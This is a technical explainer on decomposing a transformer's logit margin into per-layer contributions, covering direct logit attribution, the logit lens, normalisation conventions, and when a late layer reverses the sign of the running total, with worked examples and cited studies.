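# Layer-by-layer running totals in transformers, and how a late layer can reverse the sign of the decision

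## From layer outputs to a token's score

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer adds something to the result of the layers before it. Because of this, one can split the model's choice between two answers into one amount per layer. Summing these amounts from the first layer upwards gives a running total. On some inputs, this total favours one answer through most of the network, then changes sign in one of the last layers, and the model outputs the other answer.

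Whether such a late reversal means that the model revised an earlier decision depends on what the amounts measure, which we can see only by following the computation from text to score.

### One position on its way through the model

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its structure is simple and its dimensions are public. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a version with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 1,600 numbers, the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The scores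 for the next token come from the vector at the last position.

Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, is the only step in which information moves between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to average vectors derived from the residual streams there, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Attention is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the stream. Each head's contribution can therefore be counted separately when a whole layer is too coarse a unit.

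The second sublayer is the feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). It works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 1,600 dimensions. The model adds this output to the stream as well. The equations in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) show that the MLP receives the stream after attention in the same layer has added its output. The MLP's contribution may therefore be a response to what attention contributed.

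Before each sublayer, the model rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size and feeds that copy to the sublayer, leaving the stream itself unchanged. Most current language models use this arrangement, called pre-norm. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, so the sum described below would not hold for a model built that way.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream in a step called the final normalisation, commonly using LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned weight. The model next multiplies the normalised vector by the output matrix, which has one row of 1,600 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the vector with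 a token's row is that token's logit, or raw score. Softmax then turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

### The margin between two answers

The margin between two candidate tokens, A and B, is the logit of A minus the logit of B. A positive margin means the model ranks A above B, and a negative margin means it ranks B above A.

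The margin is also the difference between the two log probabilities. Write z(A) and z(B) for the logits and S for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Then

p(A) = exp(z(A)) / S, and so log p(A) = z(A) − log S.

The same holds for B with the same S. Subtracting one from the other cancels log S and leaves

log p(A) − log p(B) = z(A) − z(B).

With natural logarithms, the margin is measured in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that A is about seven times as probable as B, since exp(2) is roughly 7.4. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) defines the margin using log probabilities, which makes it possible to score multi-token answers. For single-token answers, the two definitions give the same number.

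Because S has dropped out, the margin does not depend on any other token and measures only how A compares with B. A can beat B by several nats while a third token beats both. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) raise a related complaint in *Summing Up The Facts* about a well-known test sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John buys flowers for someone. The margin of "Mary" over "John" isolates how the model picks the right name, but it leaves out how the model came to expect a name at all, which is a good part of predicting the word.

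Each logit is the dot product of the final normalised vector with one row of the output matrix, so the margin between A and B is the dot product of that vector with the difference between their two rows. This difference, adjusted for the learned weights of the final normalisation, is the readout direction. The stream has 1,600 dimensions, but the margin depends on this one direction. A layer can add a large vector to the stream at right angles to the readout direction and move the margin only slightly, by changing the size of the vector that the final normalisation rescales.

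### Why the decision can be divided among layers

In older feed-forward networks each layer replaces the representation it receives. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, contrast this with the transformer, where the stream after a layer is the stream before it plus the layer's output. Applying that rule to the last layer, then to the one before, and so on down to the first, gives

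final residual stream = embedding + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + (attention 2 + MLP 2) + … + (attention L + MLP L),

where L is the number of layers. For the GPT-2 of the example this is a sum of 97 vectors: the embedding (with the position vector included) and the outputs of 96 sublayers.

The equality is exact, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, even though attention and the MLP are both nonlinear. The nonlinear operations all happen inside the sublayers, and each sublayer's output is a list of numbers that is simply added to the stream. The decomposition takes these outputs as given for one particular input and doesn't explain how they were produced.

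Because each layer only adds to the stream, a late layer cannot overwrite what earlier layers put there. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it by adding its negative, and they reported hints of MLP neurons and attention heads that do this. A late layer that turns a positive margin negative must therefore add an amount of the opposite sign large enough to outweigh the total from earlier layers, unless the mean shift or the vector's size has an unusual effect in the final normalisation.

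Only that normalisation prevents the exact sum of vectors from becoming an exact sum of scores. Its divisor depends on the whole stream, so strictly speaking no term has a contribution of its own. The usual remedy is to fix the divisor at the value it took on that run of the model. This makes the normalisation linear, and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) spells out that the contributions of the embedding and the sublayers then add up. Gao and Gao found that on each prompt the summed contributions of all heads and MLPs matched the model's own logit for the answer to within 0.05 nats.

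The results of such a division vary a lot between models and tasks. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies small transformers that work on elliptic curves. Averaged over 50 trained models, the MLP in layer 1 contributed 3.2 times as much in absolute size as the MLP in layer 0, and 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head. Because of this result, the researchers went on to examine the layer 1 MLP neuron by neuron.

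In larger models, a token's score tends to come from many components. Chughtai and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as a request for the country where the Colosseum is located. Some heads raised tokens connected with the Colosseum, including "Rome" and "Italy". Others raised the names of many countries, largely regardless of the building. "Italy" won because it gained from both groups, even when it was not any single head's top token. In the 3–4-billion-parameter models that Gao and Gao studied, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats required at least seven heads. One component's contribution can therefore be real and useful without determining the answer, and this also applies to a layer whose contribution has the "wrong" sign.

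### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

This kind of accounting builds on two methods, one from 2020 and one from 2021. The older is the logit lens. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist took the whole residual stream at each layer of GPT-2, skipped the remaining layers, and applied the steps that normally follow the last one. This gave a provisional ranking of all 50,257 tokens at each layer.

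The provisional rankings were surprisingly sensible. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the eventual answer was often near the top. Among the exceptions was a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. The correct continuation, "plasma", stayed far down the ranking until the last layers, although the model only had to copy it.

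The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate its coordinates at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, but the lens would then produce gibberish. In nostalgebraist's explanation, the coordinates stay roughly constant because each layer adds a change to the same vector, and training with a penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. The essay also warns that the stream probably holds information that a ranking of tokens cannot show.

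Elhage and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same linear structure. They argued that because the stream is a sum, one should study its parts rather than treat the stream as the fundamental object. They multiplied a single head's output by the output matrix and called the result its "logit effect". Later papers call this method direct logit attribution. It calculates how much one component's output adds to a token's logit. The 2021 work studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and its analysis left out normalisation. The method also works for MLPs, because the path from an MLP's output to the logits is also linear once the final normalisation is fixed.

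Summing the direct contributions of every component up to a given depth gives nearly the same result as applying the lens at that depth, although the two methods can disagree because of how they treat normalisation.

*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits a head's influence on the logits into a direct effect, which passes straight down the stream to the output matrix, and an indirect effect, which passes through the later layers that take the head's output as part of their input. The newer method, direct logit attribution, counts only the direct effect. To capture the indirect effect, researchers have to intervene in the computation. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the model. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes.

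The direct contribution of a group of heads to the score can be much smaller than their total effect. Gao and Gao had models label sentences with invented words after a handful of examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the last six directly supplied almost all of the margin. When the class of the examples changed, the margin shifted, and a group of mostly earlier heads that collect the matching labels from the prompt directly accounted for about a quarter of the shift. Yet in a separate experiment, patching in the outputs of just twenty of these heads reproduced sixty percent of such a shift. Much of their influence reached the score through later layers, and direct attribution had counted it as the contribution of those layers. Gao and Gao call the exact sum "an accounting identity" because it balances whether or not anyone understands the mechanism.

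Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the embedding and first 31 layers together contribute +3 nats to the margin of A over B. The last layer contributes −4, so the final margin is −1 and the model outputs B, provided no third token scores higher. This arithmetic doesn't settle what we learn about the model when the earlier layers together favour A and the last layer reverses the margin.

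## Computing the running total layer by layer

The +3 and −4 nats in that example are dot products, and computing them takes one run of the model and a little arithmetic. Most of the difficulty is in choosing conventions, such as where in the running total to add a constant that no layer produced. A mistake there can produce a false late reversal or hide a real one.

### The formula

Write u(A) and u(B) for the rows of the output matrix that belong to the two answers, and g for the learned weights of the final normalisation, often called its gain. The readout direction is

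w = g × (u(A) − u(B)),

where × multiplies entry by entry. Let o(l) be what layer l adds to the residual stream at the last position, its attention and MLP outputs together. Let s be the final scale, the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream on this particular input. The direct contribution of layer l is

c(l) = w · o(l) / s.

The embedding has a contribution c(0), computed the same way, and the running total after layer l is

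C(l) = c(0) + c(1) + … + c(l).

After the last layer, C(L) equals the margin if the model adds no constants after normalising. Gao and Gao state this identity for models with RMSNorm, with one term per head and per MLP. For models with LayerNorm, we must also subtract the mean of o(l)'s entries before projecting it. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so centring each part separately gives the same total as centring the whole stream.

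All values here are in logits. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that the contributions from direct logit attribution are not additive in probability, which is one reason to use gradient-based methods.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that freezing s leaves the computed result unchanged. Every term is divided by the same positive s, so a larger s flattens the whole curve but cannot change where it crosses zero.

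The frozen scale matters more when we treat a single contribution as the effect of the component that produced it. If we removed layer l's output from the final stream and reran the normalisation, the stream's size would change, and so the divisor would change from s to some s′. The margin M would then become (s/s′) × (M − c(l)) instead of M − c(l).

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this gap for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit differed from its direct effect, which is measured with the normalisation recomputed, by 49 percent of the effect's size. The two quantities are identical in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm. The 49 percent gap is a large error in an estimate of one head's effect, but it matters less for a claim about signs,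 because s/s′ is positive and the margin after removal still has the sign of M − c(l).

### From one run to a curve

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, works through the calculation on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Its eight prompts are variants of the sentence about John and Mary. Each pair of names appears twice with the roles swapped, so each name is the right answer once.

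The first step is to choose A and B. They have to be the exact tokens the model would output. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, "Mary" with a leading space is a different token from "Mary" without one. Choosing both before looking at the profile is best, because if B is defined as whatever the model output, the final margin is negative on every prompt, and the share of prompts that "reverse" partly reflects that definition.

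The next step is to run the model once and cache the output of every sublayer at the last position, along with the final scale s. Projecting each output onto w, dividing by s, and adding the results in the order the model computed them gives the running total. The last step is to compare the final value of this total with the margin from the model's own logits. In the TransformerLens demo, the average margin over the eight prompts is 3.552 nats, and projecting the final stream by hand also gives 3.552.

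Published checks show nearly as close a match. Gao and Gao's errors were just under 0.05 nats. Rounding may account for them, because the models ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions add up to 0.04 more than the exact margin of 4.31.

The same sum works for reward models, which give a whole response a single score. One vector replaces the output matrix, and the quantity to track is the difference in score between two responses. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for such models, tests that the contributions plus the bias match the model's own reward to floating-point precision.

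If the final total differs from the margin by more than rounding error, the usual cause is a forgotten constant, a missing gain or the wrong token. This check misses some mistakes, such as swapping the outputs of two layers, which makes the curve wrong but leaves the final total correct. The size of the error also limits what the curve can show. If the running total passes zero by 0.03 nats and the final total is off by 0.05, the curve is poor evidence of a crossing.

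### What TransformerLens returns, and where the constants go

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) reproduces the source code of two library functions used for this calculation. `decompose_resid` returns the separate terms of the sum, which are the token embedding, the position embedding, and the attention and MLP outputs of each layer in turn. Projecting these terms gives their contributions. `accumulated_resid` returns partial sums, which are the residual stream on entry to each layer, after the last layer, and optionally at the midpoints between attention and MLP. Projecting these sums gives the running total directly.

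The choice of scale is easy to get wrong. With its normalisation option switched on, `accumulated_resid` by default recomputes the mean and scale for every partial sum, which is the logit lens. By default, `apply_ln_to_stack` instead divides every partial sum by the cached final scale, which gives the cumulative profile. The TransformerLens demo plots a frozen-scale curve under the heading "Logit Lens", so readers can't identify the curve in a figure from its name alone. The two curves can differ in height, and trained readouts such as the tuned lens give yet another curve.

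In the demo, the curve stays near zero until layer 7 (counting from 0), gains almost all of its height from the attention sublayer of layer 9, and falls in layers 10 and 11. It ends at 3.55, so the last two layers reduced the leading answer's lead but didn't reverse the decision.

Two loading options build centring and the gain g into the weights before the run. The first gives every matrix that writes to the stream a mean of zero, so the outputs are already centred. The second multiplies g into the output matrix. When `apply_ln_to_stack` uses the cached scale, it centres the stack if the model has LayerNorm, but it doesn't apply g. If the model was loaded without the second option, the user then has to include g in the readout direction.

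LayerNorm in GPT-2 also adds a learned vector b after multiplying by the gain. This shifts the margin by b · (u(A) − u(B)), the same amount on every input. No layer writes this amount into the residual stream, so neither `decompose_resid` nor `accumulated_resid` includes it. TransformerLens moves it into a bias on the logits. In the demo, it raises John's logit by about 1 nat relative to Mary's. Since the demo uses every pair of names in both orders, the offset cancels in the average.

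The constant doesn't cancel on a single prompt. If it is −1 and the running total for Mary over John ends at +0.6 without it, the model actually scores John higher by 0.4. Adding the constant at the end of the curve makes the plot show a late change of sign that no layer caused. Adding it at the start, with the embedding, shifts the whole curve down by 1, so every later change of sign is caused by a layer. The two conventions can place the sign change at different depths, so a paper that reports one should state which convention it uses.

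### Models with a different layout

A post-norm model normalises the stream itself, so every later normalisation rescales a layer's output. The final vector is still a sum if every scale is frozen, but if two later normalisations each halve the stream, an early output ends up at a quarter of its original size. Layer 1's contribution therefore depends on how layers 2 to L changed the scale, and the plain formula with a single s gives wrong numbers. In models that normalise a sublayer's output *before* adding it, the sum holds as long as o(l) is the normalised output, since that is the vector added to the stream.

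Some models run a layer's attention and MLP in parallel on the same input. This doesn't affect the running total at the end of each layer, but it makes the midpoint arbitrary. The model never computes a stream that contains the layer's attention output without its MLP output, so either could be plotted first. Suppose the total is +0.5, attention adds +2 and the MLP adds −3. Plotting attention first gives a peak of +2.5, while plotting the MLP first gives a dip to −2.5, though both orders end at −0.5. For such models it is safer to plot whole layers.

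A third variation caps the logits, replacing each logit z by k × tanh(z/k) for some constant k, so that no score can exceed k in size. The running total still reproduces the difference between the raw logits, so the final check has to use the logits from before the cap. The cap preserves the order of the logits, so the margin keeps its sign but shrinks. With k = 30, raw logits of 28 and 25 become about 22.0 and 20.5, which reduces the margin from 3 to about 1.5.

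### When the total changes sign

Layer l reverses the sign of the running total when c(l) has the opposite sign to C(l−1) and is larger in absolute value. The reversal is late if l is one of the last layers. Whether a layer reverses the sign depends on the total before it as well as its own contribution. For example, a contribution of −3.1 turns a total of +2.5 negative but leaves a total of +4 positive.

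Here is an invented model with six layers.

| Component | Contribution (nats) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Layer 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Layer 2 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Layer 3 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Layer 4 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Layer 5 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| Layer 6 | −3.1 | −0.6 |

The total rises to +2.5 in favour of A, then layer 6 brings it down to −0.6, so the model makes B about 1.8 times as probable as A. The total also crosses zero earlier, at layer 2, going from −0.1 to +0.3. That crossing meets the same condition but means little, because the total was still close to zero. Reports of a reversal should therefore include the peak from which the total fell.

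If layer 6 had contributed −2.4, the model would have preferred A by 0.1. A layer can therefore make nearly the same contribution on two prompts and reverse the decision on only one, because contributions vary continuously but the decision changes only when the running total crosses zero.

Several late layers can also reverse the sign together. If the running total had been +1.9 after layer 4, and layers 5 and 6 had each added −1.5, the sign would have changed at layer 6. But layer 5 would have contributed equally to the reversal, so naming only the layer where the sign changes would be misleading.

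The size of a layer's contribution depends on the length of its output and how closely that output points along w. The contribution is c(l) = |w| × |o(l)| × cos θ / s, where θ is the angle between the output and the readout direction. A strongly negative value may come from an unusually long vector that points only slightly towards B, or from a short one that points almost exactly at it. The profile shows only the product, so recording the length of each output as well helps distinguish these cases.

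### Averages can hide the crossing

Papers often plot the mean profile over many prompts. Suppose that on half of the prompts the last layer takes the total from +4 to +3, and on the other half from +1 to −1. The plotted mean falls from +2.5 to +1 and stays positive, although the last layer reversed the sign on half of the prompts.

The average can also mislead in the opposite direction, by showing a sign reversal that most prompts don't have. If nine prompts in ten go from +1 to +0.5 and the tenth goes from +1 to −9, the mean falls from +1 to −0.45, crossing zero even though only one prompt in ten does.

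Margins can vary enough between prompts that a further contribution reverses the decision on one prompt while the mean stays positive. In the TransformerLens demo, the eight margins range from 1.72 to 5.77, with a mean of 3.55. Another contribution of −2 on every prompt would lower the mean to +1.55 and reverse the sign of only one margin.

Researchers often label layers based on such averages. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies cases in which a language model writes a wrong plus or minus sign in a calculation. It splits the margin between the correct and the written sign into contributions from the embedding and from each layer's attention and MLP. It calls a layer in the last quarter of the model a "habit pusher" if its MLP favours the written sign on average, and a "corrector" if its MLP opposes that sign on average. A corrector's MLP may still favour the written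 sign on many individual problems.

For its interventions, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* reports the average change and a flip count, the number of cases in which the margin changed sign. A claim of late reversal should likewise come with the share of prompts on which the running total changes sign in the last layers, counted separately for each direction, and the distribution of the total just before the change. The paper also computes a baseline profile for every model on the same 48 arithmetic problems. This baseline helps distinguish a layer that opposes the leading answer on one kind of input from a layer that pushes in the same direction on almost all inputs.

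### Splitting a layer further

The formula applies to any set of vectors that add up to the stream, so it also works for single sublayers, heads and MLP neurons. Neurons qualify because the MLP's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times its fixed vector of output weights.

Attention and MLP sublayers may each add a constant bias vector that belongs to no individual head or neuron. Whole-sublayer outputs include these biases, but a list of heads or neurons does not, so the listed contributions may not sum to the margin unless the biases are added separately. The TransformerLens function `get_full_resid_decomposition` gives the full breakdown and collects the biases in a separate row labelled "bias".

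Splitting a layer's contribution into smaller parts can show that a small total is the sum of large contributions that mostly cancel. In the demo, two heads in layer 9 account for most of the rise, and one head in layer 10 and one in layer 11 account for much of the fall. *Sparse Readout Prism* instead splits contributions into features, which are directions that a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder) has learned to combine a few at a time. In its example, the final layer contributed only +0.7 of the 4.31-nat margin. Within that layer, features for verification and checking contributed +3.5, but other features, including a group for "assume" and related verbs, offset most of this.

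A flat stretch in a profile may therefore mean that a layer did nothing, or that it made two large contributions that cancelled out. Splitting layers into smaller components can distinguish these cases, but it also increases the number of possible groupings. With hundreds of heads to choose from, it is easy to find a set whose contributions sum to a large negative number.

### Two measured decompositions

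In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the MLP reverses the total by a wide margin. They trained small transformers to find paths through a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. The prompt names only a start and a target, so the model must learn the connections from example paths. Half of the training sequences ended in a step between two unconnected nodes, followed by a special abort token, and on these the model learned only to predict that token.

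For the decomposition, the researchers used six graphs of 300 nodes and a separate model for each, with one layer, two attention heads and a 384-dimensional residual stream. They cut correct paths at a random point, appended a node that could not follow, and recorded the logits immediately after it. The margin is the logit of the abort token minus the highest logit of any node. They then replaced the node before the appended one with a node that made the steps on both sides valid, changing only one input token. The figures below cover only inputs from which the target was still reachable, so a dead end could not explain an abort. Each final margin is the sum of the two averages beside it.

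| Input | Before the MLP | From the MLP | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | −1.0 | +22.4 | +21.4 |
| Previous node swapped, steps valid | −1.7 | −10.2 | −11.9 |

After an invalid step, the average total is −1.0 before the MLP, slightly in favour of continuing, and +21.4 after it. The total before the MLP is about the same whether the step was valid or not, so it mostly reflects a nearly constant offset rather than a judgement of the step. It would therefore be odd to interpret the sign reversal in this last sublayer as a change of decision. The information about validity must already be in the stream, since the MLP has no other input, but it lies almost entirely outside the readout direction until the MLP converts it into a preference between tokens.

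Interventions confirm the MLP's role. Without intervention, the models gave the abort token an average probability of 0.987 on the invalid inputs. When Feng and colleagues set the MLP's output to zero and reran the final normalisation, the probability fell to 0.000. Swapping the previous node brought it to 0.001.

The numbers in the table are averages, so they have the weakness just described. An average probability of 0.987 does imply that the abort token's probability was 50 percent or less on at most 2.6 percent of the inputs, so the final margin was positive on nearly all of them. The mean margin of −1.0 before the MLP does not show how many inputs had a negative margin at that point.

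The experiment also shows why the calculation should include the rival answer. On the original valid paths, the MLP added 4.0 to the abort token's logit but raised the best node's logit by far more, so its contribution to the margin was −8.1. Measuring only the abort token's logit would have made the MLP appear to favour aborting. After an invalid step, the ten largest contributors among the MLP's 1,536 neurons supplied between 63 and 87 percent of its contribution.

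In Gao and Gao's decomposition, the late MLPs opposed the correct label on average but did not reverse the decision. With twelve labelled sentences in the prompt, six per class, Qwen3-4B's average margin for the correct label was +0.68 nats. Attention contributed +0.14 in layers 21–29 and +0.66 in layers 30–35, while the late MLPs contributed −0.11. Other components and rounding account for the remaining difference of 0.01. These figures group components by type, and attention and MLPs alternate within the late layers, so they are not successive points on a cumulative profile. To outweigh the +0.80 from the two attention groups, the late MLPs' negative contribution would have had to be about seven times as large.

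When Gao and Gao flipped the class, so that the other label became correct, the margin moved by −1.33. The late attention layers moved by −1.12, the earlier group by −0.36, and the MLPs by +0.25. Adding these shifts to the original values puts the two attention groups at −0.46 and −0.22 and the MLPs at +0.14. The late MLPs therefore opposed the attention layers in both versions of the task, first with a negative contribution and then with a positive one. The shift was spread over many heads. In Qwen3-4B, 14 heads supplied half of the direct change and 46 supplied 80 percent. In SmolLM3-3B, another model they studied, the numbers were 8 and 45.

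## How the choice of readout changes the curve

The cumulative profile is one of several curves that researchers draw from the same residual streams. For other curves, they divide by a different scale, plot a probability instead of a margin, or first pass the stream through a fitted map. Some of these choices change only the height of the curve, while others can move a sign change to a different layer, remove it, or add one.

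### The same projection over two scales

Write h(l) for the residual stream after layer l at the last position, centred if the model uses LayerNorm. If the model adds no constants after normalising, the cumulative profile is

C(l) = w · h(l) / s,

where s is the final scale. The logit lens divides by s(l), the scale of h(l) itself:

D(l) = w · h(l) / s(l).

Both scales are positive, so C(l) and D(l) always have the same sign as w · h(l), and the two curves cross zero at the same layer. The curves meet at the last layer, where s(L) equals s. At every other layer, they differ by the factor s(l)/s.

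The last three layers of an invented six-layer model show how much that factor can matter.

| Layer | w · h(l) | s(l) | Logit lens | Cumulative profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +6 | 3 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +8 | 5 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 6 | −5 | 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both curves turn negative at layer 6, but between layers 4 and 5 the lens curve falls while the profile rises, because the scale grows faster than the projection. The fall at layer 6 is 2.1 nats on the lens curve and 1.3 on the profile, so anyone who reports the size of a reversal has to state which scale they used.

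The heights also mean different things. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a lens reading as the choice the model would make if it had to choose at that layer. The profile shows how much of the final margin the layers up to that point have contributed.

### When the two curves disagree on sign

The result fails if the final normalisation has a bias, which adds the constant β = b · (u(A) − u(B)) to the margin. If we include β at every layer, the lens is zero where w · h(l) = −β × s(l) and the profile is zero where w · h(l) = −β × s, so the two can be zero at different depths.

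Let β be −1, a constant push towards B. Suppose that after the second-to-last layer the projection is 6 and the scale is 4, so the lens gives 6/4 − 1 = +0.5. The last layer then adds a vector at right angles to w that raises the scale to 10, so the model's margin is 6/10 − 1 = −0.4. On the lens curve, the last layer reverses the decision. The profile divides by the final scale throughout, so it is already at −0.4 before the last layer and doesn't change. Both curves are correct. The model would choose A if the last layer were removed, but that layer added nothing in favour of B. It raised the scale, which shrank the term favouring A from 1.5 to 0.6 while the constant stayed at −1.

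A bias on the output matrix has the same effect. Many models with RMSNorm have neither bias. In those models, if the two curves differ in sign for a single pair of tokens, that points to a mistake in the calculation.

The argument also holds only if each answer is one token. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) notes that its per-layer projection is exact apart from rounding when each label is a single token, but becomes a softmax-weighted approximation when several tokens are pooled per label. Pooling can also make the sign depend on the scale. Suppose A has two spellings, each with a score of 4 before the division, and B has one spelling with a score of 5. Dividing by 1 and summing the exponentials gives log(2e⁴) = 4.69 for A and 5 for B, so B leads. Dividing by 4 gives 1.69 for A and 1.25 for B, so A leads. The two cases differ only in the length of the stream.

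The last point of a logit lens curve should match the model's output, because at the last layer the lens applies the model's own final steps to the model's own final vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how often the lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer. On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the figure for a Qwen model at the last layer was 0.2 percent. Billa attributes this to a mismatch between the final normalisation and the vectors it receives, but the model applies the same normalisation to the same vectors when it produces its output. On arithmetic prompts, Gemma-2-2B answered 65.7 percent correctly, while its curve ended at 57.3 percent. The last points on these curves were probably not the models' real outputs.

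Some software libraries return the last layer's vector after the final normalisation, so a user who normalises it again multiplies by the gain g twice. The readout direction then becomes g × g × (u(A) − u(B)), which can give the margin the wrong sign. If it does, the plot shows a reversal at the last layer that no layer produced. The usual check against the model's own margin catches this error.

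### Probability against margin

Many plots show the probability of one token at each layer. *PatchLens* describes the usual format as a heatmap in which each cell shows the top token and one number for it, such as its probability or rank. Such a number can fall while the margin rises.

Suppose the lens gives A, B and a third token the logits 2, 1 and 0. A's probability is 67 percent and its margin over B is 1. At the next layer the logits are 3, 1.5 and 5. The margin has risen to 1.5, but A's probability has dropped to 12 percent because the third token's logit rose far more than the other two. A reader who saw only A's probability would suspect that the layer had counted against A, even though it widened A's lead over B.

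Plotting the probabilities of both answers partly solves this problem. A's probability exceeds B's exactly when the lens margin is positive, so the two curves cross where the margin crosses zero. But the gap between the curves is still misleading, since in the example it shrinks from 42 to 9 percentage points while the margin grows. Curves of top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct token ranks first, have the same weakness, because any of the tens of thousands of other tokens can rank first.

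*IG-Lens* divides a token's probability among layers. Let f(h) be the probability that the final normalisation, output matrix and softmax give a chosen token when they receive the vector h. The method draws a straight line from each layer's stream to the next layer's and integrates the gradient of f along it. Such an integral equals the difference between the values of f at the two ends, so layer l's share is

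f(h(l)) − f(h(l−1)).

When we add the shares, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final probability minus the probability at a baseline vector. *IG-Lens* sets this baseline to the average residual stream over the sequence. The function includes the normalisation and softmax, so the sum is exact without holding the normalisation scale fixed.

By the same identity, each share is the change in the logit-lens probability from one layer to the next. The default version of the method computes these differences directly, without a gradient. If the user examines only some of the layers, each examined layer's share also includes the changes from the skipped layers immediately before it.

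A negative share is therefore a weaker finding than a late reversal. For example, when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct writes that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, the share for the word "capital" at layer 12, which includes everything below it, is +0.959. Layers 13 to 15 add +0.033, −0.081 and +0.080. Layer 14 lowers the probability of "capital" to about 0.91, but no other token can overtake it while it holds more than half of the probability.

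*IG-Lens* uses its shares to define an onset layer, the layer by which most of a token's probability has become readable. The paper confirms that the shares add up, but only proposes a test of whether ablating the onset layer hurts the prediction more than ablating other layers.

### Credit for lengthening the stream

If a layer's output equals one fifth of the stream it receives, adding it makes the stream 1.2 times as long without changing its direction. The projection on w and the normalization scale both grow by the same factor, so the margin does not change. If the final margin is +3, direct logit attribution still assigns the layer a contribution of 3 × 0.2/1.2 = +0.5, even though the margin would also have been +3 without the layer.

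In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) correct for this in VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers built on state-space models, which carry information along a sequence in a running state instead of using attention. VideoMamba's blocks still add to a residual stream, and its classifier reads that stream through a normalisation without bias, so the geometry is the same as in a transformer.

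If r is the stream and r̂ is the vector of length 1 in the same direction, the gradient of the normalised score is

(w − (w · r̂) r̂) / s(r).

The subtraction removes the part of w that lies along the stream, r. The remainder is perpendicular to r, so a write that only lengthens the stream adds nothing to the running total. In the video models, the removed part was 32–44 percent as long as the whole readout direction. Its length depends on the score, so the percentage would differ for another model or margin.

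Taking this gradient once, at the final stream, doesn't give a usable running total. The gradient is at right angles to the final stream, which is the sum of the embedding and all layer outputs, so their contributions add up to exactly zero whatever the margin. A sum that leaves out part of the stream can be nonzero. Trędowicz and colleagues computed such a partial sum and found that it recovered 24–35 percent of the sum obtained with the plain readout direction.

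A gradient describes only very small steps, but the median block moved the stream by 23.8 percent of its length, and the first block moved it by 97 percent. *READ* therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from the stream before a block to the stream after it. The dot product of that average with the block's output equals the change in the normalised score across the block, and these changes add up to the total. When the researchers checked this sum, its median relative error was below one in a million.

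For a whole layer, the path-average share equals the change in the logit-lens margin. Adding the running total of these shares to the starting value gives the lens curve, which, without biases, crosses zero at the same layer as the cumulative profile. A single layer's path-average share and direct contribution can still have different signs. In the table above, layer 5 has a direct contribution of +0.2, but the lens margin falls by 0.4. At the layer that reverses the total from positive to negative, both must be negative.

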